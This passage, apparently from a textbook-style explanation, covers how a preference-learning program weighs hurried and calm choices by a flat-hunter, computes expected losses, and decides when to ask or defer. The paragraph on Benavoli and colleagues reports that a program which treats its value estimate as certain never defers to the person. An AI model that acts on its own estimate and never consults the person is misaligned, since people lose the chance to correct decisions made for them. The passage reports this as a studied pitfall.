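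If the flat-hunter used take-the-best for half of their calm choices, a calm choice of A would favour strict priority by only 1.9 to 1, instead of 6.8 to 1. A calm choice of B would still count against strict priority by 10 to 1. The learner can therefore rely more on a calm choice that breaks the priority than on one that follows it.

A calm choice of B might also mean that thinking about the flats changed what the person wanted. The learner can check by bringing back the deadline. If the person returns to A, the afternoon did not permanently change their values. If they still choose B, they may have changed their mind or may just remember their last answer. The learner cannot use these choices to rule out values that change whenever a deadline is added or removed, as the second flat-hunter's did.

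### Acting while both explanations remain possible

A learner should keep both explanations if all the choices come from one condition, if the learner has only one or two calm answers, or if the person has not resolved a conflict between their answers. Keeping both does not always make a recommendation harder, because a flat with a short walk and a quiet street is a safe choice under either explanation.

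If only A and B are available, the learner has to compare the possible mistakes. After five hurried choices of A and one calm choice of B, the probability of strict priority is 24 per cent. Recommending A loses 1 point if the person is switching. Suppose recommending B loses 3 points if the walk has strict priority. The expected losses are then 0.76 points for A and 0.71 for B, so the learner should slightly favour B.

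Asking the person to choose from the same pair once more under calm conditions would reduce the expected loss to 0.14 points. If they took A again, the probability of strict priority would rise to 68 per cent and the learner would recommend A. If they took B, it would fall below 2 per cent and the learner would recommend B. The question is worth asking unless the time and trouble of answering it amount to a loss of more than 0.57 points for the person.

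*Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) gives rules for when a learner can stop asking questions. A learner that only needs to find the best of the eight flats usually doesn't need to ask about all twenty-eight pairs. It stops once the probability of losing more than the person is willing to accept is low enough. The guarantee assumes that errors are random, so it would not protect someone who answered every question with the same shortcut.

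If the walk truly has strict priority, its loss can't be measured as 3 points, or any finite number of points, on the other attributes. A learner that took this literally would recommend A even if strict priority had a probability of one in a million. Benavoli and colleagues describe a similar problem with a strict rule against killing, which would forbid driving because every trip carries some risk. To act at all, the learner has to limit how much weight an unlikely priority gets, and it can't infer that limit from the person's choices.

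The learner can also leave the decision to the person. Benavoli and colleagues analyse a program that can act, do nothing, or propose an action that the person may refuse. If the program treats its estimate of the person's values as certain and accounts for the person's random errors, it never gains by asking, because by its estimate the person can only make the decision worse. In 1,000 simulations, a program that kept only its best estimate never deferred, while programs that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. Similarly, a learner that had reached odds of 2.5 million to 1 would calculate almost no benefit from consulting the flat-hunter before booking flat A.

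Deferring to the person works best if they have time to think. If the flat-hunter is switching and the learner asks on a busy afternoon, the flat-hunter will take A 68 per cent of the time, although B suits them better. If the booking can wait until the evening, the learner should ask then, with everything about both flats on one page.
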